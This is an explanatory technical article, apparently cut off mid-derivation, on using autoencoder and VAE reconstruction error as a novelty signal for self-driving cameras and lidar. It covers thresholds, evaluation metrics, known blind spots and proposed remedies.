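# Reconstruction error as a novelty signal for vehicle cameras and lidar

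## How reconstruction error becomes a novelty score

Reconstruction-based novelty detection checks whether a camera frame or lidar scan resembles the data used to train a self-driving system. A second model, usually a neural network, learns to reconstruct ordinary frames and scans. On the road, it reconstructs each new one, and software measures the difference between the reconstruction and the original, called the reconstruction error. A large error suggests that the frame or scan is unfamiliar, and the vehicle can then slow down or switch to a simpler, more cautious controller.

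Vehicles need a novelty signal because a trained network produces an answer for any image. A network that turns road images into steering angles will return an angle for a washed-out frame from a faulty camera in the same form as for a sunny street. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. Its makers claim safety only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the vehicle will work. Chinese signs are outside that domain, but the detector may also not have learned a rare European sign within it if the sign appeared in only a few training images. Another of the paper's examples is a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. All of these are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning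 inputs unlike the driving model's training data; the opposite is in-distribution.

A novelty score is a number meant to rise as an input becomes less like the training data, so at best it measures how much reason there is to trust the driving model. A high score doesn't mean that the model's output is wrong or that a crash will follow. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) points out that a steering network may give the correct angle for an image unlike anything in its training set. Some researchers test their detectors against crashes and others against unfamiliar images, so their results can differ.

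### From frame to alarm

The method rests on one assumption: a model that has only ever rebuilt normal frames will rebuild abnormal ones badly. The usual argument for it is shortage of room. An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses the input to a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt images lie close to the originals. Because the code is much shorter than the frame, the network cannot simply copy, and it has to rely on regularities in the training images. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, spell out the inference that most of the field draws from this. A compression scheme fitted to one kind of image should be poor at compressing other kinds, so the reconstruction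 error can serve as a measure of novelty. (They go on to show that the inference often fails.)

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) shows the effect of compressing 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into codes of different lengths. With 16 numbers in the code, the reconstructed digits are legible, and with 64 they are much better. With 8, a 4 is reconstructed as a 9. This kind of failure is useful for novelty detection because the decoder replaces something it cannot reconstruct with something it can, and software can measure the difference between the input and the output.

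The next step compares the two images pixel by pixel. Most detectors square the difference at each pixel and average the squares over the frame, which gives the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(x_k-\hat{x}_k\right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the real frame, $\hat{x}$ the reconstructed one, $K$ the number of pixels, and $x_k$ and $\hat{x}_k$ the brightness of pixel $k$ in each. The squared differences form an error map, which shows where in the image the two frames differ. Averaging them gives a whole-frame score, a single number that doesn't show where the differences are.

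Engineers need a threshold to decide which reconstruction errors should trigger an alarm. To set it, they run the autoencoder on frames from nominal conditions, the ordinary driving that the training data cover, and collect the errors. A common choice is the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of those errors stay below. Any later frame whose error exceeds the threshold triggers the alarm. The procedure requires no examples of hazards, which is a major advantage because nobody can collect images of everything that might go wrong.

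A threshold at the 99th percentile of nominal errors flags one nominal frame in a hundred by construction, or about one false alarm every three seconds at 30 frames a second. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real novelties. Some later simulator studies fit a Gamma distribution to the nominal errors and set the threshold from its tail, but the trade-off remains. Whether the false alarm rate holds on a new drive depends on how closely the drive resembles the frames used to set the threshold.

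### A four-pixel example

Take a camera with four pixels, two above and two below, and brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the training frames the upper pixels show sky and the lower ones road, and the sky is always about twice as bright as the road. One number is then enough for the code. The encoder computes

$$h=\frac{2x_1+2x_2+x_3+x_4}{10}$$

and the decoder returns $2h$ for each sky pixel and $h$ for each road pixel. Suppose the 99th percentile of the nominal errors is 0.002. The table follows an ordinary frame, and then the same frame with a white box on the right side of the road.

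| Pixel | Ordinary frame | Rebuilt | Squared error | Frame with box | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.0004 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.0100 |
| Upper right | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0004 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.0196 |
| Lower left | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.0016 |
| Lower right | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.2704 |
| Frame average | | | 0.0004 | | | 0.0754 |

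The ordinary frame has the code $h=0.40$ and an error of 0.0004, which is under the threshold. The box raises the code to 0.46. The decoder cannot produce a bright road pixel next to a dark one, so it brightens the whole image slightly. The error rises to 0.0754, nearly 38 times the threshold, and triggers the alarm. About nine tenths of the error is at the pixel with the box. The rest is spread over pixels where nothing has changed, so an error map does not show exactly which pixels changed.

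### What a variational autoencoder adds

Many driving detectors use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE's encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training keeps that distribution close to a fixed one, called the prior, to reduce gaps in the latent space, the space of all possible codes. An ordinary autoencoder may leave large gaps there, and decoding a point from one gives meaningless output, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains.

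Training minimises the sum of two terms for each frame:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\left[\lVert x-g(z)\rVert^2\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The first is the reconstruction term. Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes $z$ that the encoder assigns to frame $x$, and $g(z)$ is the image that the decoder makes from a code. The double bars with the exponent 2 denote the sum of squared pixel differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over codes drawn from $q$. The constant $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise that the model allows at each pixel. This term is a squared error because the noise is assumed to be Gaussian; a different assumption would give a different error measure.

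The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. When the encoder's distribution is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in dimension $j$ of a code with $J$ dimensions, the term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right)$$

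The penalty is 0 for a dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 2.3 for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Without the penalty, the encoder could shrink every $\sigma_j$ towards zero, and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder.

Lowering one of the two terms tends to raise the other. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) expresses their relative weight through the variance $\tau^2$, with a smaller variance giving pixel errors more weight relative to the KL penalty. Too much weight on the KL term blurs reconstructions of ordinary frames, which raises the errors on those frames and therefore the detector's threshold.

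### Scoring the code instead of the picture

A detector can also test whether the code itself is unusual, without using the rebuilt image. Denouden and colleagues do this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a code lies from the average training code, allowing for correlations between dimensions.

The four-pixel camera shows how a score in latent space differs from reconstruction error. Suppose the training codes average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The frame with the box has the code 0.46, only 1.2 standard deviations from the average, so a latent-space score would not flag it, but reconstruction error would. A very dim frame, with sky at 0.2 and road at 0.1, has the code 0.10, six standard deviations from the average. A latent-space score would flag this frame, but the decoder returns exactly 0.2 and 0.1, so the reconstruction error is zero.

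Denouden and colleagues therefore added the two scores together, after dividing each by its standard deviation on familiar validation images so that neither would dominate. They trained autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time and treated the other nine as novel. At the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score separated familiar from novel digits better for eight of the ten digits, but worse for the 1 and much worse for the 5. Combining the scores is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't always help. The name "VAE detector" doesn't specify which score is used.

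### Where the comparison image comes from

The scoring steps need a picture of what the frame would look like if everything in it were normal, but an autoencoder is not the only way to produce one. The categories in Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner's survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), updated to include newer generative models, suggest three ways. The detector can compress and decode the frame, as above. It can resynthesise the scene from a label map that marks each pixel as road, car, sky and so on, in the hope that an object without a proper label will not reappear. Or it can use a learned prior, which is a generative model's representation of normal driving data, to predict the next frame or to remove noise added to the current one.

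The reconstruction method affects what counts as a mismatch. An image resynthesised from labels keeps the layout of the scene but loses its exact appearance, so the raw pixel difference from the original is high almost everywhere. Bogdoll and colleagues describe systems that instead train another network to compare the two images.

### Measuring whether the score works

Researchers test a detector on frames they know to be familiar or unfamiliar, or on drives they know ended well or badly. The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar frames, or of drives that ended badly, that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of familiar frames, or of drives that ended well, that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so a detector set to catch nearly every real event also gives many false alarms.

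The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) allows comparison without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones.

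A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare hazards are, and on the road they are very rare. Suppose a drive contains 10,000 harmless frames and 10 hazardous ones, and every hazardous frame scores higher than 9,500 of the harmless frames and lower than the other 500. The AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold low enough to catch all 10 hazardous frames also flags those 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, that is 500 false alarms in five and a half minutes. If the test set had contained 10,000 hazardous frames with the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.95, but about 95% of the alarms would be real.

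Average precision depends on how rare real events are. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and average precision is the mean of the precision values at each real event when the frames are sorted from highest score to lowest. In the drive with ten hazards, it is about 0.011, compared with roughly 0.001 for guessing. The score is therefore about ten times better than chance but would still make a poor alarm.

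Common advice is to prefer precision-based measures whenever positives are rare. *As easy as APC* (2021), a machine-learning paper on time series, recommends this because the curve behind AUROC can look far too optimistic in such cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this advice as a general rule. The paper finds that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision summarises, is not generally better for comparing models and can unduly reward improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. A driving monitor might then gain average precision by getting better at detecting a common hazard while still missing a rare one. This objection concerns choosing between models and doesn't change the calculation of the 500 false alarms. Anyone deciding whether to install a monitor needs the false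 positive rate at a stated threshold.

AUROC alone can hide poor performance at a particular threshold. In digit experiments by Denouden and colleagues, the autoencoder for the digit 8 reached a middling AUROC of 0.778 on reconstruction error, but at the threshold where its true positive rate was 95%, its false positive rate was 99.8%.

### Origins in driving

The idea was in use before the current interest in deep learning. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* added a second set of outputs to a small steering network, so that it reconstructed its own 30-by-32-pixel input as well as outputting a steering direction. Pomerleau scored the match by correlation because squared difference is also affected by harmless changes in overall brightness and contrast. On a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane path widened into a two-lane street, reconstruction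 error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92. His group used the score to set the speed of its test vehicle and to choose between networks trained for different roads. Pomerleau attributed the success to the network's few hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A system trained on a large and varied driving dataset lacks that narrow range, and may well have many more hidden units.

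Richter and Roy (2017) revived the method with deep networks in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. They drove a model race car using a network that predicted collisions from camera images, and trained an autoencoder on the same images. When the reconstruction error passed the 99th percentile of the training errors, the car stopped using the network's predictions and reverted to a safe, slower behaviour, collecting new training images as it went. In familiar surroundings, it travelled 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. *Fare* (2025), a framework for robots that navigate by camera, still treats failures as out-of-distribution inputs, and adds a step that recognises the cause so that the robot can choose how to recover.

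Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, moved to a full-scale vehicle, a Toyota Prius. They recorded about four hours of driving around Boston, kept a quarter for testing, and trained a VAE that reduced the 39,600 values of each colour image to 25 numbers. One of the 25 was the steering command, so the same network produced both the steering command and the novelty signal.

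The system used a more elaborate score than mean squared error. For each frame, it drew 20 codes from the encoder's distribution, decoded them all, and computed a mean and standard deviation for every pixel. It then took the absolute difference between the real pixel and that mean, divided it by the standard deviation, and averaged the results over the image. An error therefore counts for less where the decoded images vary a lot. In ordinary frames, they varied most around adjacent vehicles, on the distant horizon and in roadside snow, because a code of 25 numbers cannot hold such detail. This means the score discounts errors around other cars, which seems a drawback for a monitor used in traffic.

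The system's threshold was the 95th percentile of the daytime training scores, so it flags one in twenty daytime training frames. It flagged 97% of night frames and every frame from a camera whose white balance had failed. Night and failed white balance both alter the whole picture. The result shows that a reconstruction score can separate day from night for one car and one camera.

Subtler novelty is harder to detect. Chen and colleagues report that Richter and Roy already expected pixel-wise error to fail on scenes more varied than their hallways. When Chen and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on real road images from Mountain View, California, it produced blurry reconstructions of both familiar and unfamiliar frames. They could cleanly separate the road images from footage of an indoor model track only after making two changes. They replaced the raw images with maps of the pixels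 that mattered to the steering network, and they replaced squared error with a measure of structural similarity.

In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) reproduced a demonstration from Richter and Roy's paper in which an autoencoder was trained on handwritten digits and then tested on letters. The method classified all 100 test digits as known and all 100 letters as novel. They then removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training set and repeated the test. The method still flagged the letters as novel, but it classified 83% of the omitted digits as known.

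## Why autoencoders can reconstruct objects they have never seen

Training minimizes an autoencoder's reconstruction error on normal frames but doesn't penalize it for reconstructing other inputs well. Rausch and colleagues omitted the digits 2, 3 and 5 from training in their experiment. These digits consist of curves and strokes that also occur in the other seven, so a network that can reconstruct those seven can probably reconstruct most of a 3. Similarly, road scenes share edges, corners and flat patches with almost anything that might fall onto the road. Researchers have studied the problem mainly through algebra and small experiments, often on handwritten digits, and have tried only some of the remedies on driving data.

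### Points along a line

Take a camera with two pixels, and training frames in which both pixels are equally bright, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. On a graph with one pixel's brightness on each axis, these frames lie along a diagonal line. A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, can rebuild them all from one number:

$$h=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\qquad \hat{x}_1=\hat{x}_2=h$$

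The mean squared error is $(x_1-x_2)^2/4$. A frame with brightnesses 0.8 and 0.2 lies off the line and has an error of 0.09. A frame with both pixels at 50 is far from all the training data, but its error is zero because it lies on the line. The error depends only on the distance from the line. The dim frame in the four-pixel example had zero error for the same reason.

A real camera can't return a brightness of 50 when white is 1, which limits how far an input can be from the training data. But a real frame has many thousands of pixels, and an autoencoder with a longer code can reconstruct points on a surface of many dimensions instead of a line. Most of that surface may be far from any training frame.

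### From the line to real networks

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove the general version. They start with principal component analysis, which finds the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most and keeps only an input's position along them. Let the columns of a matrix $V_d$ hold those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that $V_d^TV_d$ is the identity matrix. The method rebuilds an input $x$, written as a row of numbers, as $xV_dV_d^T$. Now choose any $d$ numbers $c$ and construct the input $a=cV_d^T$. Then

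$$aV_dV_d^T=cV_d^TV_dV_d^T=cV_d^T=a$$

and the reconstruction error is exactly zero. Since $c$ can be as large as anyone likes, an attacker can start at the outer edge of the training data and move outward until $a$ is further than any chosen distance from every training point.

The same proof covers linear autoencoders that have reached the lowest possible training loss, because an older theorem shows that their codes use the same $d$ directions. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one.

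The proof for nonlinear networks covers only a toy case, in which the data lie on a diagonal line and the network is the simplest one with ReLU units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes expect larger ReLU networks to behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network acts as a single linear map. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly there, the error eventually rises.

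Their experiments on two-dimensional data support this. They trained small autoencoders that compressed each point to one number, using a single cluster of 100 points, two such clusters, and 100 points scattered around a parabola. With ReLU units, zones of near-perfect reconstruction extended well beyond the data. For the single cluster, the error in those zones was lower than in much of the region the normal points occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, avoided this on the single cluster, but with two clusters they created a band of low error in the empty gap between the clusters. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also harder to train.

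In their image experiments, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then decoded a grid of codes into images and measured how well the network rebuilt each one. When they trained it on 4, 5 and 7, one code outside the range of the training codes produced a shape that was none of the three. The network rebuilt that shape with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training digit. When they trained it on 0 and 1, a code on the border between the two classes in latent space produced a blend of the two digits. The error for that blend was 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training digit.

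The comparison is somewhat unfair because the autoencoder's own decoder produced these shapes and so could reproduce them, whereas real digits contain detail that two numbers can't encode. The experiment shows that blind spots exist but doesn't measure how often a natural image falls into one. One apparent blind spot was harmless because it decoded to a 1 written at an unusual slant, which a good detector should accept. Others appeared or disappeared depending on the choice of digits, the random seed or even one more pass through the training data. An engineer therefore can't determine from normal data alone whether a particular network is safe. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots deliberately, using an optimiser when the latent space is too large to inspect by eye.

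### Too much range or too little

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) treat reconstruction between groups and reconstruction beyond the data as one failure, and also describe an opposite failure. They assume that normal data come in several kinds, each forming a surface that is roughly flat up close.

Suppose three numbers describe a frame: overall brightness, the amount of shine from a wet road, and the amount of snow. The training data contain wet streets and snowy streets at every brightness, but never shine and snow together. Yamaç and colleagues' *union* contains the frames of either kind. The larger *join* contains every combination of the three numbers. The *meet* contains only what the two kinds share, which here is brightness. The distances from two frames to these sets are as follows.

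| Frame | To the join | To the union | To the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shine 1, snow 0 (normal) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shine 1, snow 1 (never seen) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

An autoencoder that can output the whole join gives both the normal frame and the unfamiliar one an error of zero, so it misses the unfamiliar frame. The paper calls this join blindness. The autoencoder would still detect an object that needs a fourth number to describe it. An autoencoder that can output only the meet gives the normal frame a large error and raises a false alarm, which the paper calls meet preference. To avoid both failures, the detector should be able to output only the union.

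A linear autoencoder that reconstructs wet frames and snowy frames exactly also reconstructs their sums exactly, because its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input. An autoencoder must therefore be nonlinear to reconstruct those frames exactly but not their sums. Nonlinearity isn't sufficient, though, because ordinary training doesn't limit what the network can output for inputs outside the training set.

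These conclusions hold under conditions that real networks satisfy only approximately. The distances in the table equal reconstruction errors only if the network sends every input to the nearest point it can output. The proof of meet preference concerns linear autoencoders whose code is too short, and it needs further assumptions about the data. Still, Yamaç and colleagues found an example of join blindness on MNIST. An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 had a large error on 8 but a small one on 1. These were real handwritten digits, unlike the shapes that Bouman and Heskes decoded from latent space.

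### Learning to compress instead of learning roads

With enough capacity, an autoencoder can come close to copying its input. *BoRAD* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies across many object classes, calls this the identity shortcut and defines it as a code that keeps nearly all the information in the input. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by You and colleagues, who found that fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers all tend towards this shortcut.

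In an extreme case from Yamaç and colleagues' tests on photographs, an ordinary autoencoder rebuilt heavily blurred images almost as accurately as sharp ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure on which higher means a smaller error, was 62.7 decibels for the blurred images and 63.0 for the sharp ones. Across 16 test settings with noise, blur, rain or underwater haze, the autoencoder's average AUROC was 0.504, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

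A longer code can make reconstruction error a weaker novelty signal, but the effect depends on the familiar class. Denouden and colleagues varied the code length from 2 numbers to 798, slightly more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. With the digit 2 as the familiar class, the AUROC of the reconstruction error fell from 0.900 with 4 numbers to 0.696 with 64 and 0.652 with 798. With the digit 1, it stayed at about 0.998 at every length. Shortening the code doesn't remove the problem. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code to keep their networks from simply copying the input, but the networks still reconstructed some unfamiliar inputs well.

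Convolution also contributes, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere in the image and so learns mostly local patterns. Filters that can reproduce the edge of a lane marking can also reproduce the edge of a suitcase. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, give shared local edges as one reason why autoencoders rebuild anomalies, and a decoder strong enough to handle unusual codes as another. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that autoencoders tended to produce a lower-quality copy of the whole road scene whatever it contained, so the regions with the largest errors usually weren't the unexpected objects.

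Skip connections make copying even easier. They carry the output of an encoder layer directly to a decoder layer, bypassing the code, so the length of the code no longer limits how much of the input the decoder receives. Engineers add them because they make training easier and keep fine detail.

*Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this account. The study treated empty simulated motorways as normal and any vehicle as an anomaly. It compared several kinds of autoencoder, scoring each by reconstruction error and by a classifier applied to the latent code. Convolutional autoencoders with skip connections performed best, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.993 on images from two simulators.

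The result shows that skip connections don't always ruin a detector, but the task was easy. The two training sets had 256 and 389 images, all of similar empty roads. In the first simulator most vehicles were yellow, which would stand out against grey asphalt. When Mosin and colleagues repainted those vehicles grey or removed all colour, they found a strong colour bias. A network trained on only a few hundred images of grey roads may fail to reconstruct yellow paint, whether or not the paint is on a vehicle.

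### Tighter codes

The oldest remedy is to shorten the code until it has room only for normal data. *Noise & pattern* (2025), a paper on finding structural defects, argues that this leaves the training objective unchanged, so training still rewards the network only for visual accuracy, whether or not the input is normal. Shortening the code also loses detail in normal inputs, as Yamaç and colleagues describe.

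Lis and colleagues tested this remedy on roads by rebuilding an earlier detector that compresses 8-by-8-pixel patches of road into 20 hidden units. They trained it on road patches from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from different cities. It improved considerably when they evaluated it only on the road area of test images, but it performed much worse on a second set of images with different road textures from those in Cityscapes. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) likewise says that low-capacity autoencoders should preserve smooth asphalt and alter obstacles but can't cope with textured surfaces.

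Later designs restrict what the network has to rebuild. *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021) attaches a module with a small bottleneck to a network that labels the scene, and trains the module to reconstruct only the drivable surface. A poorly reconstructed patch of road then counts as a sign of an anomaly. The module uses no capacity on buildings or trees, so a short code is more workable. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) addresses the texture problem by redesigning the bottleneck to represent several different-looking kinds of road.

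### Memory modules

Gong and colleagues leave the code at an ordinary length but forbid the decoder to use it directly. Their network stores $N$ typical codes, $m_1$ to $m_N$, which it learns from normal data. For a new input with code $z$, it measures the similarity between $z$ and each stored code and turns the similarities into weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The decoder receives only the mixture

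$$\hat{z}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i m_i$$

The network could still reconstruct an anomaly by combining many stored codes. To prevent this, it sets weights below a small threshold to zero and rescales the rest, and a training penalty favours combinations of only a few codes. When Gong and colleagues trained the network on the digit 5 and gave it a 9, it produced a 5 shaped somewhat like the 9, whereas the version without memory reconstructed the 9 well.

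The average gains were smaller than that example suggests. On MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 0.571 to 0.609. On three surveillance video datasets, it rose by 0.015 to 0.024. Without the extra steps that limit the mixture, memory performed slightly worse than no memory on the largest of the three. The module added only about 0.4 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, so computing time is not the main drawback. Bouman and Heskes argue that the memory severely weakens reconstruction and makes the network harder to train. A moving car also sees far more variety than those surveillance datasets contain, so it would presumably need a much larger memory.

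In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) tested memory modules in a driving simulator. They trained on more than 30,000 frames of normal simulated traffic and tested on 13 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. One network reconstructs optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames, using memory at several levels and skip connections. A second network predicts the next frame.

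Given the vehicles' true positions, the memory autoencoder alone reached an AUROC of 0.675 and the full system reached 0.810. When an object detector had to find the vehicles and the researchers fine-tuned the whole system, the AUROC was 0.670. None of the reported comparisons removes only the memory, so they don't show how much it contributes. Sudden braking is also a change in a familiar object's behaviour, which is a different problem from detecting an unfamiliar object.

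### Training on synthetic anomalies

Another approach is to train the network on examples it should fail to reconstruct. Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017), in *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network Using Negative Learning*, alternate between training the network to reduce reconstruction error on normal images and training it to increase the error on a smaller set of anomalies.

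A test on real road images used 24,800 small patches of asphalt from a video of Japanese motorways, with 500 grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalies. An ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of around 0.875, and it became better at rebuilding the photographs the longer it trained on asphalt. Negative learning raised the AUROC to nearly 0.96, but the test anomalies came from the same collection as the training anomalies, which made the test easier than a real road would be. An MNIST experiment is more encouraging about unfamiliar anomalies, because a network given only the digits 3 and 5 as negative examples also failed to rebuild random shapes it had never seen.

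As Munawar and colleagues acknowledge, negative learning works only when normal data are much more uniform than anomalies. Patches of asphalt meet this condition, but whole street scenes may not, because they already contain much of what the network would have to unlearn.

Engineers can also create artificial anomalies by damaging normal images, then train the network to restore the originals. *Noise & pattern* recommends damaging only part of each image and varying the shape, texture and opacity of the damage. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) offers an explanation of why this training can also work on real defects. By learning many such corrections, the network learns to move any damaged input back towards the normal data, even if it hasn't seen that kind of damage before.

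Yamaç and colleagues' Push and Pull training adds a second requirement. For a normal input $s$, a damaged copy $\tilde{s}$ and the network's output $\hat{s}$ for the copy, the loss is

$$d(\hat{s},s)+\max\left(0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde{s},s)-d(\hat{s},\tilde{s})\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance between images and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The first term pulls the output towards the clean original. The second penalises an output that stays too close to the damaged copy. With $\alpha=1$ and damage of size 0.3, that penalty disappears once the output is at least 0.3 away from the copy. Training also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on undamaged inputs. An optional second stage freezes the first autoencoder and trains another one, in the same way, on its codes.

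Bouman and Heskes's network had an AUROC of 0.866 on the MNIST task with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits. Lengthening its code from 2 numbers to 9 raised the AUROC to 0.893, and adding Push and Pull raised it to 0.897. The second stage, together with masking and a penalty on dense codes, raised it to 0.929. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than Push and Pull. Push and Pull had a much larger effect on degraded photographs, raising the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. The AUROC on rain rose from 0.440 to 0.946, even though the training damage did not include rain.

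The method also made reconstructions of clean images less accurate. In the blur test, their quality fell from 63.0 to 43.4 decibels, which means roughly 90 times the squared error. The guarantee behind the method covers only damage close to that used in training. Yamaç and colleagues report no test on anomalies in driving scenes.

### Adding distance in latent space

Denouden and colleagues add the code's distance from the average training code to the reconstruction error. This combined score should detect inputs that are on the line but far beyond the training data. The distance takes little computation because it needs only the mean and covariance of the training codes. How much it helps depends heavily on the length of the code, as the AUROCs for the digit 2 show.

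| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

At 16 and 64 numbers, the combined score is higher than either score at 4 numbers, so adding the distance more than offsets the drop in the reconstruction error's performance. At 798 numbers, adding the distance makes the detector worse.

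Each of these autoencoders learned a single digit, so its codes had one centre. With several kinds of normal data, the average of all the codes may lie between groups. Bouman and Heskes's blend of 0 and 1 also sits between two groups, so measuring distance from the average could make it look especially normal. Driving data contain many such groups, from motorways to car parks, but Denouden and colleagues tested the combined score only on handwritten digits. Mosin and colleagues scored simulated motorway images by their codes, but as an alternative to reconstruction error rather than in combination with it.

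## Why fog, darkness and plain surfaces can score as familiar

A blank wall is easier to reconstruct than a busy street, even for a network that has never seen a wall. An unfamiliar frame can therefore get a low novelty score because it contains little detail. Researchers call this complexity bias. They first measured it on datasets of small images, mostly with likelihood instead of reconstruction error.

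The likelihood is the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image. Papers often report it in bits per dimension, the number of bits needed to store each colour value of the image using the model, so fewer bits mean a more likely image. Likelihood and reconstruction error are related, because a VAE's training loss is an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood and reconstruction error is one of the loss's two terms. But a result for one measure doesn't automatically hold for the other.

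### House numbers that look more normal than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns each image into a code of the same size and can turn it back without loss, so the image's likelihood can be computed exactly. CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.389, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones.

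The same thing happened with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour got the best score of all, at 0.589 bits.

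The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer is about variance. They approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average image, assume that both datasets have the same average, and restrict Glow so that it stretches space equally for every input. The gap in average log-likelihood is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p]\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

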